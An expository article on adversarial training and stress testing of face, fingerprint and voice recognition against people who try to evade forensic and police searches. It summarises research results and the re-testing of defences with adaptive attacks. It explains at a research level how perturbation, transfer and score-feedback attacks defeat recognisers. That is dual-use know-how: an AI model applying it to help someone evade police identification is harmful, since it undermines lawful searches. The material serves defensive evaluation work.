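# Adversarial training and stress testing of biometric recognition against deliberate evasion in forensic use

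## How forensic biometric search works and how people try to evade it

Biometric recognition is the automatic recognition of people from measurements of their bodies or behaviour, most often the face, fingerprints, iris or voice. Police use it to identify who left a mark at a crime scene or who appears in camera footage. Border agencies check travellers against lists of wanted people, and forensic laboratories compare a trace with a known person's sample. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, quote a British Home Office committee from the time of the Habitual Criminals Act of 1869 that already wanted to find out "readily, and with certainty" whether a prisoner was in the register.

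Some people in the register try to avoid being found by damaging their fingertips, covering part of the face, disguising the voice or altering a photograph before an office receives it. Evasion is any such attempt to keep a system from linking a sample to one's own stored record; researchers also call it dodging, obfuscation or concealment. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they train a model on inputs altered to make it fail, and with stress tests, which are planned trials under hostile or extreme inputs. How well either works against a determined person depends on how a search runs and on what that person can know about it.

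### From capture to candidate list

Biometric systems are used for verification and identification. Verification compares one sample with one record, as when an airport gate checks a traveller's face against their passport. Identification compares one sample, the probe, with a collection of stored records, the gallery, to find out whose sample it is. *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025), a report for law enforcement officers by Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses a fingermark from a crime scene as its standard example of identification.

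Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, lay out the automated part of a face search, and Europol describes the list and the human check that follow. Put together, the steps are these:

1. A camera captures the probe. In a police search this may be a frame from a shop's security camera, with no cooperation from the person in it.
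2. A face detector, which is a separate model, finds the face in the image, and software crops the image to that region.
3. Alignment software turns and scales the crop until the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions, then resizes it to the dimensions that the recognition model takes.
4. The recognition model, a deep neural network, turns the face into an embedding: a list of numbers, computed so that samples of one person lie close together.
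5. The system compares this embedding with the embedding of every record in the gallery, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common.
6. The system returns a candidate list with a score for each record. It may keep only the records above a threshold, the similarity score above which two samples count as a match.
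7. A human examiner compares the probe with the candidates and decides whether any of them is worth pursuing.

The early steps can substantially affect accuracy. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding alignment raised the accuracy of one face model, FaceNet, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors.

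Fingerprint and voice searches follow a similar sequence but compare different features. Most fingerprint systems compare minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks, although Jain and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers were already trying deep networks for fingerprints too. Speaker recognition relies mainly on the shape of the sound spectrum, which reflects the speaker's vocal tract. According to Europol, a fingerprint match can serve as proof after experts have found at least 12 corresponding minutiae (some countries require more). A face match only gives investigators a lead, which they must verify.

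Human verification protects only against wrong candidates, because an examiner cannot recover a correct one that the search left off the list. Whether evasion succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on what happens before step 7.

A small example shows how evasion lowers a similarity score. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but those in this example have three. Each is scaled to length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. A wanted man's gallery record is (0.6, 0.8, 0). An ordinary new photograph of him gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Jain and colleagues give 0.36 as the threshold for ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, so this is a clear match. If he alters his appearance or the image so that the model produces (0, 0.28, 0.96), the similarity to his own record falls to 0.8 ×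 0.28 = 0.22, which is below the threshold, and the system misses him.

Suppose the gallery also holds a stranger's record, (0.64, −0.6, 0.48). The altered probe scores 0.29 against the stranger's record, higher than against the record of the probe's owner. If the system returns only records above the threshold, the examiner gets an empty list. If it returns the highest-scoring records even when they fall below the threshold, the stranger comes first, and in a gallery of millions, many strangers may rank above the owner.

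A lower threshold would have caught him. Croft and colleagues, who also work with ArcFace, use 0.15 in an illustration. At that threshold, the altered photograph still matches its owner, but it also matches the stranger.

### The error rates

Every test of a recognition system involves a trade-off between missing the right person and identifying the wrong one. Detectors that look for signs of tampering can also err in two ways, by missing tampering or by flagging an unaltered sample.

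| Rate | The share it measures |
|---|---|
| False match rate | Different-person pairs that the system wrongly matches |
| False non-match rate | Same-person pairs that the system wrongly misses |
| Equal error rate (EER) | Either of the two rates above, at the threshold where they are equal |
| Attack success rate | Attack attempts that achieve their aim |
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Attacks that a detector passes as genuine |
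| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Genuine samples that a detector flags as attacks |

The success rate of an evasion attack on a one-to-one comparison is the false non-match rate on altered samples. In a database search, the corresponding failure is a search that does not return the right record even though the database contains it. In 2021, Jain and colleagues collected the best results at the time from tests by NIST, the US standards institute. With thresholds set so that one in a thousand searches for people not in the database still returned a candidate, face search missed 5.8% of the people who were in a database of 12 million. In a 2012 NIST evaluation, search with all ten fingers missed 0.1% in a database of 5 million.

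The face figure is about five years old and the fingerprint figure much older, and both describe ordinary samples. Poor samples cause misses even when nobody is trying to evade the search. Jain and colleagues reported that searches using fingermarks lifted from surfaces ranked the right record first about 70% of the time in a gallery of 100,000, compared with about 99% for rolled prints in a gallery of a million. An agency that already misses three marks in ten because of smudges and partial contact will have trouble telling which misses were caused by deliberate evasion.

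Detectors need different reporting. Busch (2024), who leads the working group behind the international standard on presentation attacks, advises in *Presentation Attack Detection* against giving an equal error rate for them. The recommended figure is the BPCER at a fixed APCER, for instance the share of honest people the detector stops when it lets through 5% of attacks. At a border with 10,000 honest travellers a day, a BPCER of 1% means that 100 of them are sent to a side room, and an agency has to know that number at the level of security it intends to run. The standard also defines the APCER separately for each kind of attack instrument, so that an average doesn't conceal poor detection of make-up by a detector that is good at detecting masks.

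### Evasion and impersonation

The ISO/IEC 30107 standard covers presentation attacks, which are made in front of the sensor with an object or an altered body trait. It recognises two kinds of attacker: impostors, who want the system to match them to somebody else's record (impersonation), and "identity concealers", who want to avoid a match to their own record (evasion).

An impostor needs the system to report a match, which is the result a concealer tries to avoid. A phone or an office door opens on a match, so an impostor who fails to match stays outside, and a person who merely evades recognition gains nothing. On a watch list, a match gets the traveller stopped. Busch therefore links the concealer to what engineers call negative identification, a search whose desired result is that the person is not on the list. A police database search works the same way, so the evader succeeds if it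 returns no match.

Lowering the match threshold makes a passport gate less strict but a watch-list search more strict. In *Security in biometric systems*, Serratosa (2020) mentions a news story about people on a watch list who got through the controls at London's main airport around the 2012 Olympics, and guesses that the airport had lowered its acceptance thresholds to keep people moving. That guess is reasonable for the gate that compares a face with a passport, but a lower threshold on the watch-list search would have caught more people. The two checks therefore need separate settings, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

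Serratosa describes people who combine the two aims by taking on another identity to hide their own. A passport photograph blended from two faces works this way. This is evasion because the person on the list is trying to avoid being matched to his own record.

Europol writes that people in the field largely accept that biometric evaluations tend to consider only attackers who want to impersonate someone, and adds that in law enforcement "the concealer attack is equally relevant". This is a judgement made with the help of about ten named biometrics researchers, including Busch, not a count of published evaluations. It is consistent with the full-system rate that both Europol and Busch present, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of impostor attempts that a verification system accepts. The operator of a watch list needs to know how often a listed person goes unmatched,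 which this rate does not measure.

Europol says that most of the vulnerabilities researchers have reported are still at the laboratory stage, and that heavily regulated police systems may be far less susceptible than commercial products built cheaply. That is plausible, but Europol has little operational data to compare with the laboratory results. While drafting its report, it found that the field has no mechanism for reporting presentation attacks and therefore no good statistics. Authorities that do record attacks do so nationally at best, and under differing codes. Serratosa suspects that authorities also keep cases quiet to avoid revealing weaknesses.

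Successful evasion leaves nothing to report, so the known cases are mostly those that were detected. In 2010 a young man wearing a silicone mask of an elderly man passed the controls in Hong Kong and boarded a flight to Canada. Europol's account credits his detection to a flight attendant who noticed how young his hands looked. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore only weak evidence that few people try to evade recognition. Laboratory success rates, even high ones, also reveal little about how many people succeed in practice, so it is more useful to ask what resources a real evader has.

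### What the evader knows and risks

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, including its parameters. Black-box attackers, who lack this access, often use transfer attacks, in which they compute the alteration on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box access is realistic, because developers seldom release their systems' parameters. They describe a middle case in which the attacker needs the model only once, to train a generator of altered images.

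High accuracy on a standard benchmark does not show that a face recognition model can resist evasion. An undefended model offers little resistance to an attacker with full access to it. In *StyleAT* (2026), seven models without special defences were all more than 99% accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy under white-box attack fell as the perturbation budget (the largest change the attack may make to the input) grew. In 2021, Jain and colleagues reported that images from one attack generator reduced ArcFace's rate of correct matches from 99.82% to 0.17%, with the false match rate held at 0.1%.

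An evasion attack computed on one face recognition model is less likely to succeed when transferred to another. In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025), a baseline evasion attack succeeded in 99% of attempts on the model it was computed on, and in 31%, 40% and 44% on three others. Impersonation transferred better than evasion on two of the three models, in one case by a wide margin (70% against 44%), although evasion might seem easier because an evader only has to move away from his own record, while an impostor has to land near a particular one. These are baseline results, which the research aims to improve on.

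Even an attacker who has the right recognition model can fail because of the face detection step that comes before it. Croft and colleagues gave the attacker the exact model and varied only the face detector, using 3,000 photographs of celebrities. In the worst pairing of detectors, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 22% because the alteration no longer lined up with the cropped face. In many other pairings it stayed above 90%. They then found a way to improve transfer across unknown preprocessing by up to 27%, so an unusual detector is not a reliable defence.

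In the standard, attack potential combines an attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. People who evade forensic searches are highly motivated, since most people who obscure their biometrics, Serratosa writes, are on lists and wanted by the police. But they usually know little about the system they are trying to evade. A fugitive cannot submit trial images to a police database and see the scores. He cannot see the threshold either, and often does not know which product the agency uses. He also learns little from the outcome. If nobody arrests him, the alteration may have worked, nobody may have searched, or an officer may have decided to wait.

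A failed attempt at a border can also lead to arrest on the spot, with the disguise as evidence of intent. An agency that has kept the probe can search with it again later. An evader gets few attempts and has to choose a method that will work the first time, which is presumably one reason the recorded cases feature crude physical changes rather than computed ones.

Someone attacking a commercial product, by contrast, can buy the phone or open an account with the service, try as often as the product allows, and keep whatever works. Access to scores alone helps a lot. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) tested an attack on near-infrared face recognition that used only the models' output labels and probabilities. It succeeded in 65% of evasion attempts and 52% of impersonation attempts, compared with 38% and 19% for a transfer attack. The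 two attacks also differ in method, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, but it is in the expected direction. Many published success rates assume an attacker with at least this much information, so they overstate what a fugitive could do against a closed police system. The difference is smaller if the agency's vendor sells the same model to the public.

Europol notes that in several countries, passport applicants bring or upload their own photograph, which gives them full control over the image that becomes the official record. Someone trying to evade recognition can therefore alter the photograph before any official sees it. Applicants have less control over their passport fingerprints, because officials capture them live and on site.

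Europol's diagram of a biometric system marks eight points of attack. The first is at the sensor, and the other seven are inside the digital system, where an attacker would have to tamper with software, intercept data or edit the database. Those seven are computer security problems, and a better recognition model would do little to prevent them. The attacks that training and testing can address use an altered body or object at the sensor, or an altered image that the agency accepts as a genuine photograph.

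### Where a defence can sit

The most direct defence is a recogniser that still matches the altered sample. In the example above, it would still give the disguised man an embedding near (0.6, 0.8, 0). Adversarial training is the most popular way to build such a recogniser, according to Kilany and Mahfouz. It slows training, and they warn that models hardened against particular attacks stay vulnerable to others. If it works, the false non-match rate on altered samples falls, but a fair test must also check that the false match rate has not risen. The test should also include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, because a motivated person can read the published research.

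Another option is to leave the recogniser unchanged and add a detector that looks for signs of tampering. Some detectors use extra sensors, for instance to measure how skin reflects light, and others analyse the image the system already has. A variant tries to remove the tampering from the image before recognition, ideally only when the detector has flagged it, so that untampered samples are not altered. Detectors are weak against new kinds of fakes. Jain and colleagues cite studies of fake fingerprints in which detection accuracy fell below 10% on a material that researchers had left out of the detector's training. Europol reports the same problem with detectors of computer-generated faces, which rarely recognise a type of fake they were not trained on.

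A detector also helps an agency less against evasion than against impersonation. Flagging an impostor is enough to deny them entry, but when the detector flags an evader, the agency knows that something is wrong with the sample and still does not know who the person is.

Somebody has to act on the alarm, so the procedures around the model are also a defence. Europol considers in-person checks in a fully controlled environment the best protection against presentation attacks. It recommends that authorities take identity photographs live, at the counter, so that applicants cannot submit an altered file. Serratosa points out that an immigration officer can look at a traveller's fingertips, or ask for a second trait when the first gives a poor reading. These measures do not require knowing how the alteration was made, so a new method does not automatically defeat them. However, they do require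 the person to be in front of an official. When an agency has only a face from a street camera or a voice from an intercepted call, it has to rely on the recogniser, the detector and the examiner's eye or ear.

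## Adversarial training of face recognition models

Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to face recognition and compared the resulting models with 15 ordinary ones, measuring both the gain in robustness and the loss of ordinary accuracy. The figures are six years old, but other researchers still test the adversarially trained models that Yang and colleagues released.

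### The objective and one training step

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the model's weights to make its average error on the training photographs as small as possible. In adversarial training, the developer minimises the average error on the worst altered version of each photograph. Yang and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, which in slightly simplified notation is:

min over θ and W of (1/n) Σ [ max over η of L( f(x + η), y, W ) ], where every entry of η lies between −e and e

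Here x is one of n training photographs and y is the identity of the person in it. The recognition model f, with weights θ, turns a photograph into an embedding. W is a table with one row of weights for each identity in the training set. The loss L is large when the model gives the correct identity a low probability. The perturbation η is the change to the pixel values, and e is the perturbation budget. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the most damaging change within the budget. The outer minimum represents the developer, who picks the weights that limit the damage.

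Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it. The most common approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), and training with it goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of labelled photographs.
2. It looks for the worst perturbation of each one. It computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the budget. It repeats this several times (nine in RobFR).
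3. It computes the loss on the altered photographs, using the correct identities.
4. It updates θ and W to lower that loss, and moves on to the next batch.

The program has to repeat the search for every batch, because perturbations that caused errors with the old weights may not do so with the new ones. With nine search steps, it computes about ten gradients per update instead of the one used in ordinary training, which accounts for most of the extra computation.

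PGD training uses only the loss on the altered photographs. TRADES, the other method that Yang and colleagues tested, minimises the ordinary loss on the unaltered photograph plus a constant, β, times a measure of how far the model's output on the altered photograph departs from its output on the unaltered one. Its inner search looks for the perturbation that shifts the output most, regardless of the correct identity. The developer can set β low to favour ordinary accuracy or high to favour stability. In plain PGD training, the only comparable setting is the perturbation budget. Kilany and Mahfouz present TRADES as a way to limit how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy.

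### A linear example

A model with one weight per pixel value shows the source of both the vulnerability to evasion and the drawback of adversarial training. Let the score be s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let a score above 0 mean a match. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most e reduces the score by lowering the values that have positive weights and raising those that have negative weights. Changing a value by e lowers the score by e times the absolute value of its weight, so the total reduction is e × Σ|w|.

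A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. If every weight has size 0.001 and the budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file, the score can fall by 37,632 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 1.18. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.006. A model can therefore be very stable under random noise and still fail under a change of the same size computed to lower the score.

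Adversarial training minimizes this model's loss under the worst perturbation. For a pair that should match, a standard loss is log(1 + exp(−s)), which shrinks as the score s rises. The worst perturbation lowers the score to s − e × Σ|w|, so the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−s + e × Σ|w|)), which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. Training can reduce this loss by raising the scores of unperturbed matching pairs or by making the weights smaller, and it keeps a weight only if the weight adds more to the score than the attacker can subtract through it.

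Suppose that in matching pairs each pixel value favours a match by 0.02 on average. With weights of 0.001, these small contributions add up to a score of 0.75, a comfortable match. The perturbation lowers the score by 1.18 to −0.43, a miss. If a model instead relies on only 200 pixel values, each favouring a match by 0.2, with weights of 0.02, its score without the perturbation is 0.80, and the perturbation can lower it by only 0.13.

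Adversarial training makes a model rely less on the first kind of evidence, which is faint and widespread, and more on the second. But the first kind helps the model tell people apart in ordinary photographs, so a model that no longer uses it will confuse some people it used to distinguish.

Deep networks behave like linear models only near a given image, and their slopes differ from one image to the next, so developers need the search in step 2. A formula would be enough for a linear model.

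### Training on known faces, searching for unknown ones

The objective above treats face recognition as classification, since W has one row for each person in the training set. A police gallery consists of other people, so the developer discards W after training and keeps only f. As *DiffMI* (2025) explains, modern systems compare embeddings so that an operator can enrol new people without retraining the model.

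Adversarial training therefore enforces a different property from the one an agency needs. In training, an altered photograph counts as correct if it is more similar to its own identity than to any other in the training set. In a search with a threshold, its similarity to the person's stored record must exceed a fixed value. Suppose an alteration lowers the similarity to the right identity from 0.80 to 0.25, while the most similar wrong identity reaches 0.15. The classifier still picks the right person, but a search at the threshold of 0.36 used in the previous section misses them. The training loss rises as the lead over the other identities shrinks, so the two aims overlap, but the objective includes neither the threshold nor people outside the training set.

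One remedy is to train on the embeddings themselves. *StyleAT* uses a triplet loss, which compares three photographs at a time: an anchor, a second photograph of the same person, and the photograph of somebody else in the batch that most resembles the anchor. The loss is zero only when the anchor is more similar to the second photograph than to the third by a set margin. Adversarial training perturbs the anchor, so each comparison resembles a small search in which the right person must rank above the most similar stranger. However, a batch has only 32 image pairs, so the most similar stranger in it resembles the anchor much less than the closest of several million would.

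### What RobFR measured

Yang and colleagues tested verification on several public datasets, chiefly Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), whose standard test has 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs. They set each model's threshold to the value that made it most accurate. With full access to the model, they searched for the smallest change to one photograph that reversed the decision, using same-person pairs to test evasion and different-person pairs to test impersonation. They trained the hardened models on a separate dataset, with changes limited to 8 brightness steps.

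The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and the median smallest change, in brightness levels out of 255, needed for an attack to succeed when it alters the image in repeated small steps. In each cell, the first figure is for an ordinary model and the second is for an adversarially trained model with the same kind of loss. The pairing is approximate because the two models may differ in other ways too.

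| Loss function | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Change needed for evasion | Change needed for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (plain classification) | 99.6% → 91.3% | 1.66 → 10.34 | 1.41 → 10.23 |
| SphereFace | 99.6% → 88.9% | 1.50 → 9.88 | 1.25 → 12.69 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% → 85.0% | 1.41 → 9.88 | 0.92 → 10.64 |
| CosFace | 99.7% → 86.2% | 1.78 → 9.83 | 1.09 → 10.02 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% → 87.7% | 1.72 → 9.89 | 1.25 → 11.42 |

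For all 15 models trained without adversarial training, a change of less than two brightness steps was enough for evasion in half the pairs. Larger networks resisted attacks somewhat better than small ones, but the models with the best benchmark accuracy had no clear advantage. Attacks computed on other models also succeeded against a commercial Microsoft service in 76.7% of evasion attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts.

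Adversarial training increased the change needed for evasion by a factor of 5.5 to 7. TRADES did slightly better than PGD training: evasion required 10.59 steps, and accuracy was 91.0%. Filters that transform the image before recognition barely reduced accuracy, but evasion required only 2 to 4.6 steps with them.

The gain against impersonation was larger in every row, between 7 and nearly 12 times. Yang and colleagues conclude that impersonation is the harder attack, but in their own white-box tests it needed the smaller change for 14 of the 15 ordinary models. The threshold is a likely reason. Embeddings of two strangers usually have a similarity near 0, and the most accurate threshold for ArcFace in this test was about 0.28, so a stranger has to change the similarity less than the owner of a record who starts at, say, 0.7. Adversarial training with the four specialised face losses made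 evasion the easier attack. Protection against impersonation, where the gain was larger, is less useful for a police search than protection against evasion.

On 6,000 pairs, the fall in accuracy from 99.6% to 91.3% raises the number of errors from about 24 to about 522. The specialised loss functions reduced accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points more than plain PGD training did, and gave no better protection against evasion.

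Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, tested four of the hardened models at a stricter and more realistic setting, with the false match rate at 0.1%. The models accepted only 39%, 28%, 13% and 52% of pairs of unaltered photographs of the same person. The individual figures are imprecise, because the LFW test has 3,000 different-person pairs and a false match rate of 0.1% corresponds to just three of them, but all four are far too low for a working system.

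Ordinary open-source models reach a false match rate of 0.1% at a cosine similarity somewhere above 0.2, while the hardened models needed between 0.48 and 0.92. These higher thresholds suggest that the hardened models lost accuracy because their embeddings of different people had moved too close together. Similarities that would be a strong match in an ordinary model occurred between strangers. This is expected from the linear example, because a model whose output changes little when the pixels change also has less room to separate people who look alike. Kilany and Mahfouz likewise attribute the lost accuracy to distortions of the embedding space.

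### Changes outside the budget

Yang and colleagues' budget limits the change to any single pixel value. They also measured the average change over the whole image, which they had not trained the models to withstand. By that measure, PGD training raised the median change needed for evasion from 0.84 to 2.37 steps. That is a factor of 2.8, less than half the factor of 6.2 under the limit used in training, so the protection carried over only in part.

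People who want to avoid a camera search mostly change how they look, as the previous section described, and such changes are far larger than eight brightness steps. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives some indication of how hardened models cope with large changes, although it tested no deliberate attacks. It simulated 20 kinds of image damage, such as blur, fog, noise and partial covering, and 10 changes of appearance, including age, expression, head position and make-up, each at five levels of severity. On LFW, ordinary models lost at most about 4% of their accuracy to the changes of appearance and considerably more to image damage. The paper also tested ten models with defences, including PGD training and TRADES, and found limited improvements.

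That result is not very surprising, because PGD training penalises sensitivity to thousands of tiny coordinated changes, whereas ageing or a turned head alters the strong evidence that a hardened model has learned to rely on.

Kang and colleagues also found that three commercial services detected no face in 20% to 35% of the images, averaged over the 20 kinds of damage. Training the recogniser cannot fix these failures, because the images never reach the recognition step.

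*StyleAT* gives a more direct comparison by measuring how pixel-level adversarial training affects accuracy under two attacks. BoundStyle uses an image generator to make visible edits, such as slight ageing or a change of pose or lighting. DiffPrivate also makes visible edits but, according to *StyleAT*, adds faint pixel noise that accounts for part of its effect. Training on pixel perturbations improved accuracy under DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 percentage points, but changed accuracy under BoundStyle by about one point in either direction.

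Kim and colleagues tested a different kind of attack, which uses a synthetic face that looks like one person to a human but matches another in the system. Against Amazon's commercial face comparison service, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time at the default threshold. Against the four hardened RobFR models, it never succeeded at a false match rate of 0.1%. A model with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee against perturbations below a stated size, let through 76% to 91% of the same attacks, depending on the type of face.

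The perfect score looks much less impressive given how few genuine pairs these models accept. A model that rejects half or more of genuine pairs will also reject most impostors. When Kim and colleagues loosened the thresholds to maximize accuracy, which gave false match rates of 7% to 17%, a version of the attack computed on another model succeeded in 4% to 83% of attempts.

Strictness is probably only part of the explanation. The main attack relies on similarity scores returned by the target system, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the hardened models' unusual scores misled it. In support, they found that a version of the attack that doesn't use those scores did slightly better than the main one against the hardened models, while the reverse was true for the certified model. The tests cover only impersonation. Someone trying to avoid recognition benefits when a model rejects genuine pairs,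 and would often evade these four models with an ordinary photograph.

### Training on changes of appearance

Recent work has reduced the loss of accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz mention two newer training methods that do so but give no figures. Apart from an adversarially trained entry in a 2025 competition, covered in a later section, the most encouraging results come from *StyleAT*, published in September 2026. It differs from RobFR's hardened models in its training data and starting point.

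The developers fine-tune a finished, accurate model. Each training step combines a loss on unaltered photographs, a loss on photographs edited by a weak, fast version of BoundStyle, and a loss on edited photographs with added pixel perturbations. The weight on the first loss protects accuracy on unaltered photographs, much as the first term does in TRADES. The scheme was feasible because BoundStyle is fast, taking about 8 seconds per image at full strength, compared with 79 seconds for DiffPrivate. Even so, one training run took about four days on eight graphics processors, after about nine processor-days of preparation.

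The main test was evasion, with thresholds set at a false match rate of 1%. The figures below are the shares of same-person pairs that one network, a ResNet, still matched when the attacker had full access to the model, including the defence. Of these pairs, 216 came from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face.

| Photographs | LFW, before → after | VGG-Face, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.1% → 99.5% | 100% → 100% |
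| BoundStyle, low budget | 93.5% → 97.7% | 84.0% → 88.5% |
| BoundStyle, second-highest budget | 70.8% → 84.3% | 59.6% → 65.4% |
| BoundStyle, highest budget | 39.5% → 50.7% | 34.6% → 35.3% |
| DiffPrivate, highest budget | 33.8% → 47.2% | 17.4% → 18.1% |

On LFW at the second-highest budget, the share of missed pairs fell from 29% to 16%, with no measured loss on unaltered photographs. DiffPrivate was not used in training, so the improvement in the last row is evidence that the defence extends to an unseen attack. An earlier defence, trained on partly covered faces, did worse than no defence at most BoundStyle budgets.

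The gains nearly vanish on VGG-Face at the highest budgets. Those budgets are also the least realistic, because human judges often no longer recognised the edited face as the same person. At budgets where the person stays recognisable, the defence helps moderately but still misses a substantial share of altered faces.

Adversarial training helps far more when the attacker does not know about it. When DiffPrivate edits were computed on the undefended version of another network, RepVGG, the hardened version matched 88.9% of the LFW pairs at the highest budget, and the undefended one matched 38.0%. The hardened version matched only 50.0% when the attacker computed the edits on it directly. A fugitive facing a closed police system is closer to the first case, and a person who can obtain the vendor's current model is closer to the second. All of these edits were digital, so the results apply better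 to uploaded photographs than to a physically changed face in front of a camera.

### What a lost point costs in a large gallery

Accuracy on a balanced test is the average of the share of same-person pairs that the model matches and the share of different-person pairs that it keeps apart. A one-point drop in accuracy can therefore mean two more misses in every 100 searches for a person who is in the gallery, or two more false matches in every 100 comparisons with strangers. In the gallery of 12 million faces from the previous section, those extra false matches would add 240,000 wrong records to a single search. No examiner could review that many, so the agency would raise the threshold, which would reduce false matches but increase misses.

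The test settings in this section are all far too loose for a gallery of 12 million records. A false match rate of 1%, as in *StyleAT*, would return 120,000 strangers per search, and the 0.1% that Kim and colleagues used would return 12,000. The agency needs a rate near one in 12 million to return only about one stranger per search. Returning a fixed list of the 50 highest scores has the same problem, because the list includes the right record only if fewer than about four strangers in a million outscore it. A test with a few thousand pairs cannot measure rates that low, and a hardened model that performs as well as the original at 1% may be clearly worse in this range.

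A loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs can outweigh the whole benefit of hardening, even if it is too small to notice in a benchmark. Suppose an agency runs 10,000 searches a year for people who are in its gallery, and 1% of them have altered their photographs. If hardening recovers 13.5% of the altered ones, the gain on LFW at BoundStyle's second-highest budget, the agency finds about 14 more people. If hardening also adds one percentage point to the misses on ordinary photographs, the agency misses 99 more of the other 9,900. On these assumptions, hardening increases the total number of people found only when more than about 7% of those searched for are evading. Nobody knows the true share, for the reasons given in the previous section, and an agency may value finding one determined fugitive above making several routine identifications.

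The StyleAT test was too small to exclude such a loss. The hardened ResNet missed one of the 372 unaltered pairs, but a model with a true miss rate of 1% would miss at most one about one time in nine.

An agency could keep its ordinary model for routine work, leaving those searches unaffected, and run a second search with a hardened model when the first finds nobody or an examiner suspects tampering. The second search would return its own wrong candidates. Because embeddings from different models are not comparable, the agency would also have to compute and store a second embedding for every record in its gallery. It would need to test the hardened model at the size of that gallery, which none of these studies did.

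## Re-testing published defences with attacks designed against them

StyleAT's developers attacked their own model, as most developers of defences do. They know the defence best, but they also benefit from a good result, and their attack may fail because it is weak. Other researchers have therefore re-tested published defences with adaptive attacks, which they design after the defence is complete.

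Most re-tests concern general image classifiers. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. An ordinary classifier labels about 95% of them correctly, but almost none once an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The scores do not apply to face search, but the causes of failure are still relevant because most were testing mistakes that the developer of a face recogniser can make just as easily.

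### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks overcame six of these completely and one partly. The developers' claims held up for the other two, which were adversarially trained models.

PGD searches for images that fool the model by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel value to raise the loss. If a defence makes the gradient useless, the search fails and the developer records a success, even though such images still exist.

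In the linear example from the previous section, a perturbation lowered a matching pair's score from 0.75 to −0.43, causing a miss. Suppose the developer now rounds every score to two decimal places. A tiny change to one pixel value almost always leaves the rounded score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. It returns the photograph essentially unaltered, and the developer reports that no attack succeeded. Rounding has blocked only one way of finding the perturbation, which still lowers the score to −0.43, so an attacker who finds it another way causes the same miss.

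Real defences do this less obviously, and often by accident. Some contain a step with no usable gradient, like the rounding above. Others process the image at random, so the gradient differs between runs. Still others pass the image through so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

One of the seven defences recoded each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it had achieved 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its developers' attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% that a model with adversarial training alone retained. Another defence randomly resized each image and padded its edges. Athalye and colleagues carried out a stronger attack that its developers had dismissed as "computationally impossible", and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

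They also list signs that a test has gone wrong. One is that a single-step search does better than one with many steps, or that an attacker without full access does better than one with it. Another is that the success rate does not rise with a larger perturbation budget, or stays below 100% when there is no limit. Readers of a vendor's test report can check for these signs without running an attack.

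### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Developers responded to the criticism by testing more of their defences adaptively. The share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each built on a different idea, and overcame them all with attacks that were consistently simpler than the developers' own. Twelve of the thirteen development teams replied and confirmed the results.

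The table covers seven of them. Except in the last row, the figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

| Defence | Developers' test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Network units that switch on and off abruptly, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Classifiers whose combined answers form an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ from one another | 48% | 0% |
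| Blending the image with random others, on an adversarially trained model | about 57% | 44% |
| Deleting random pixels and rebuilding the image, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| A set of adversarially trained detectors, one per category | 55% | 37% |
| A detector that checks how the output reacts to noise | 71% of attacks detected | 0% detected |

The budget was about 8 brightness steps throughout, except for the networks trained to differ, where it was about 2.5.

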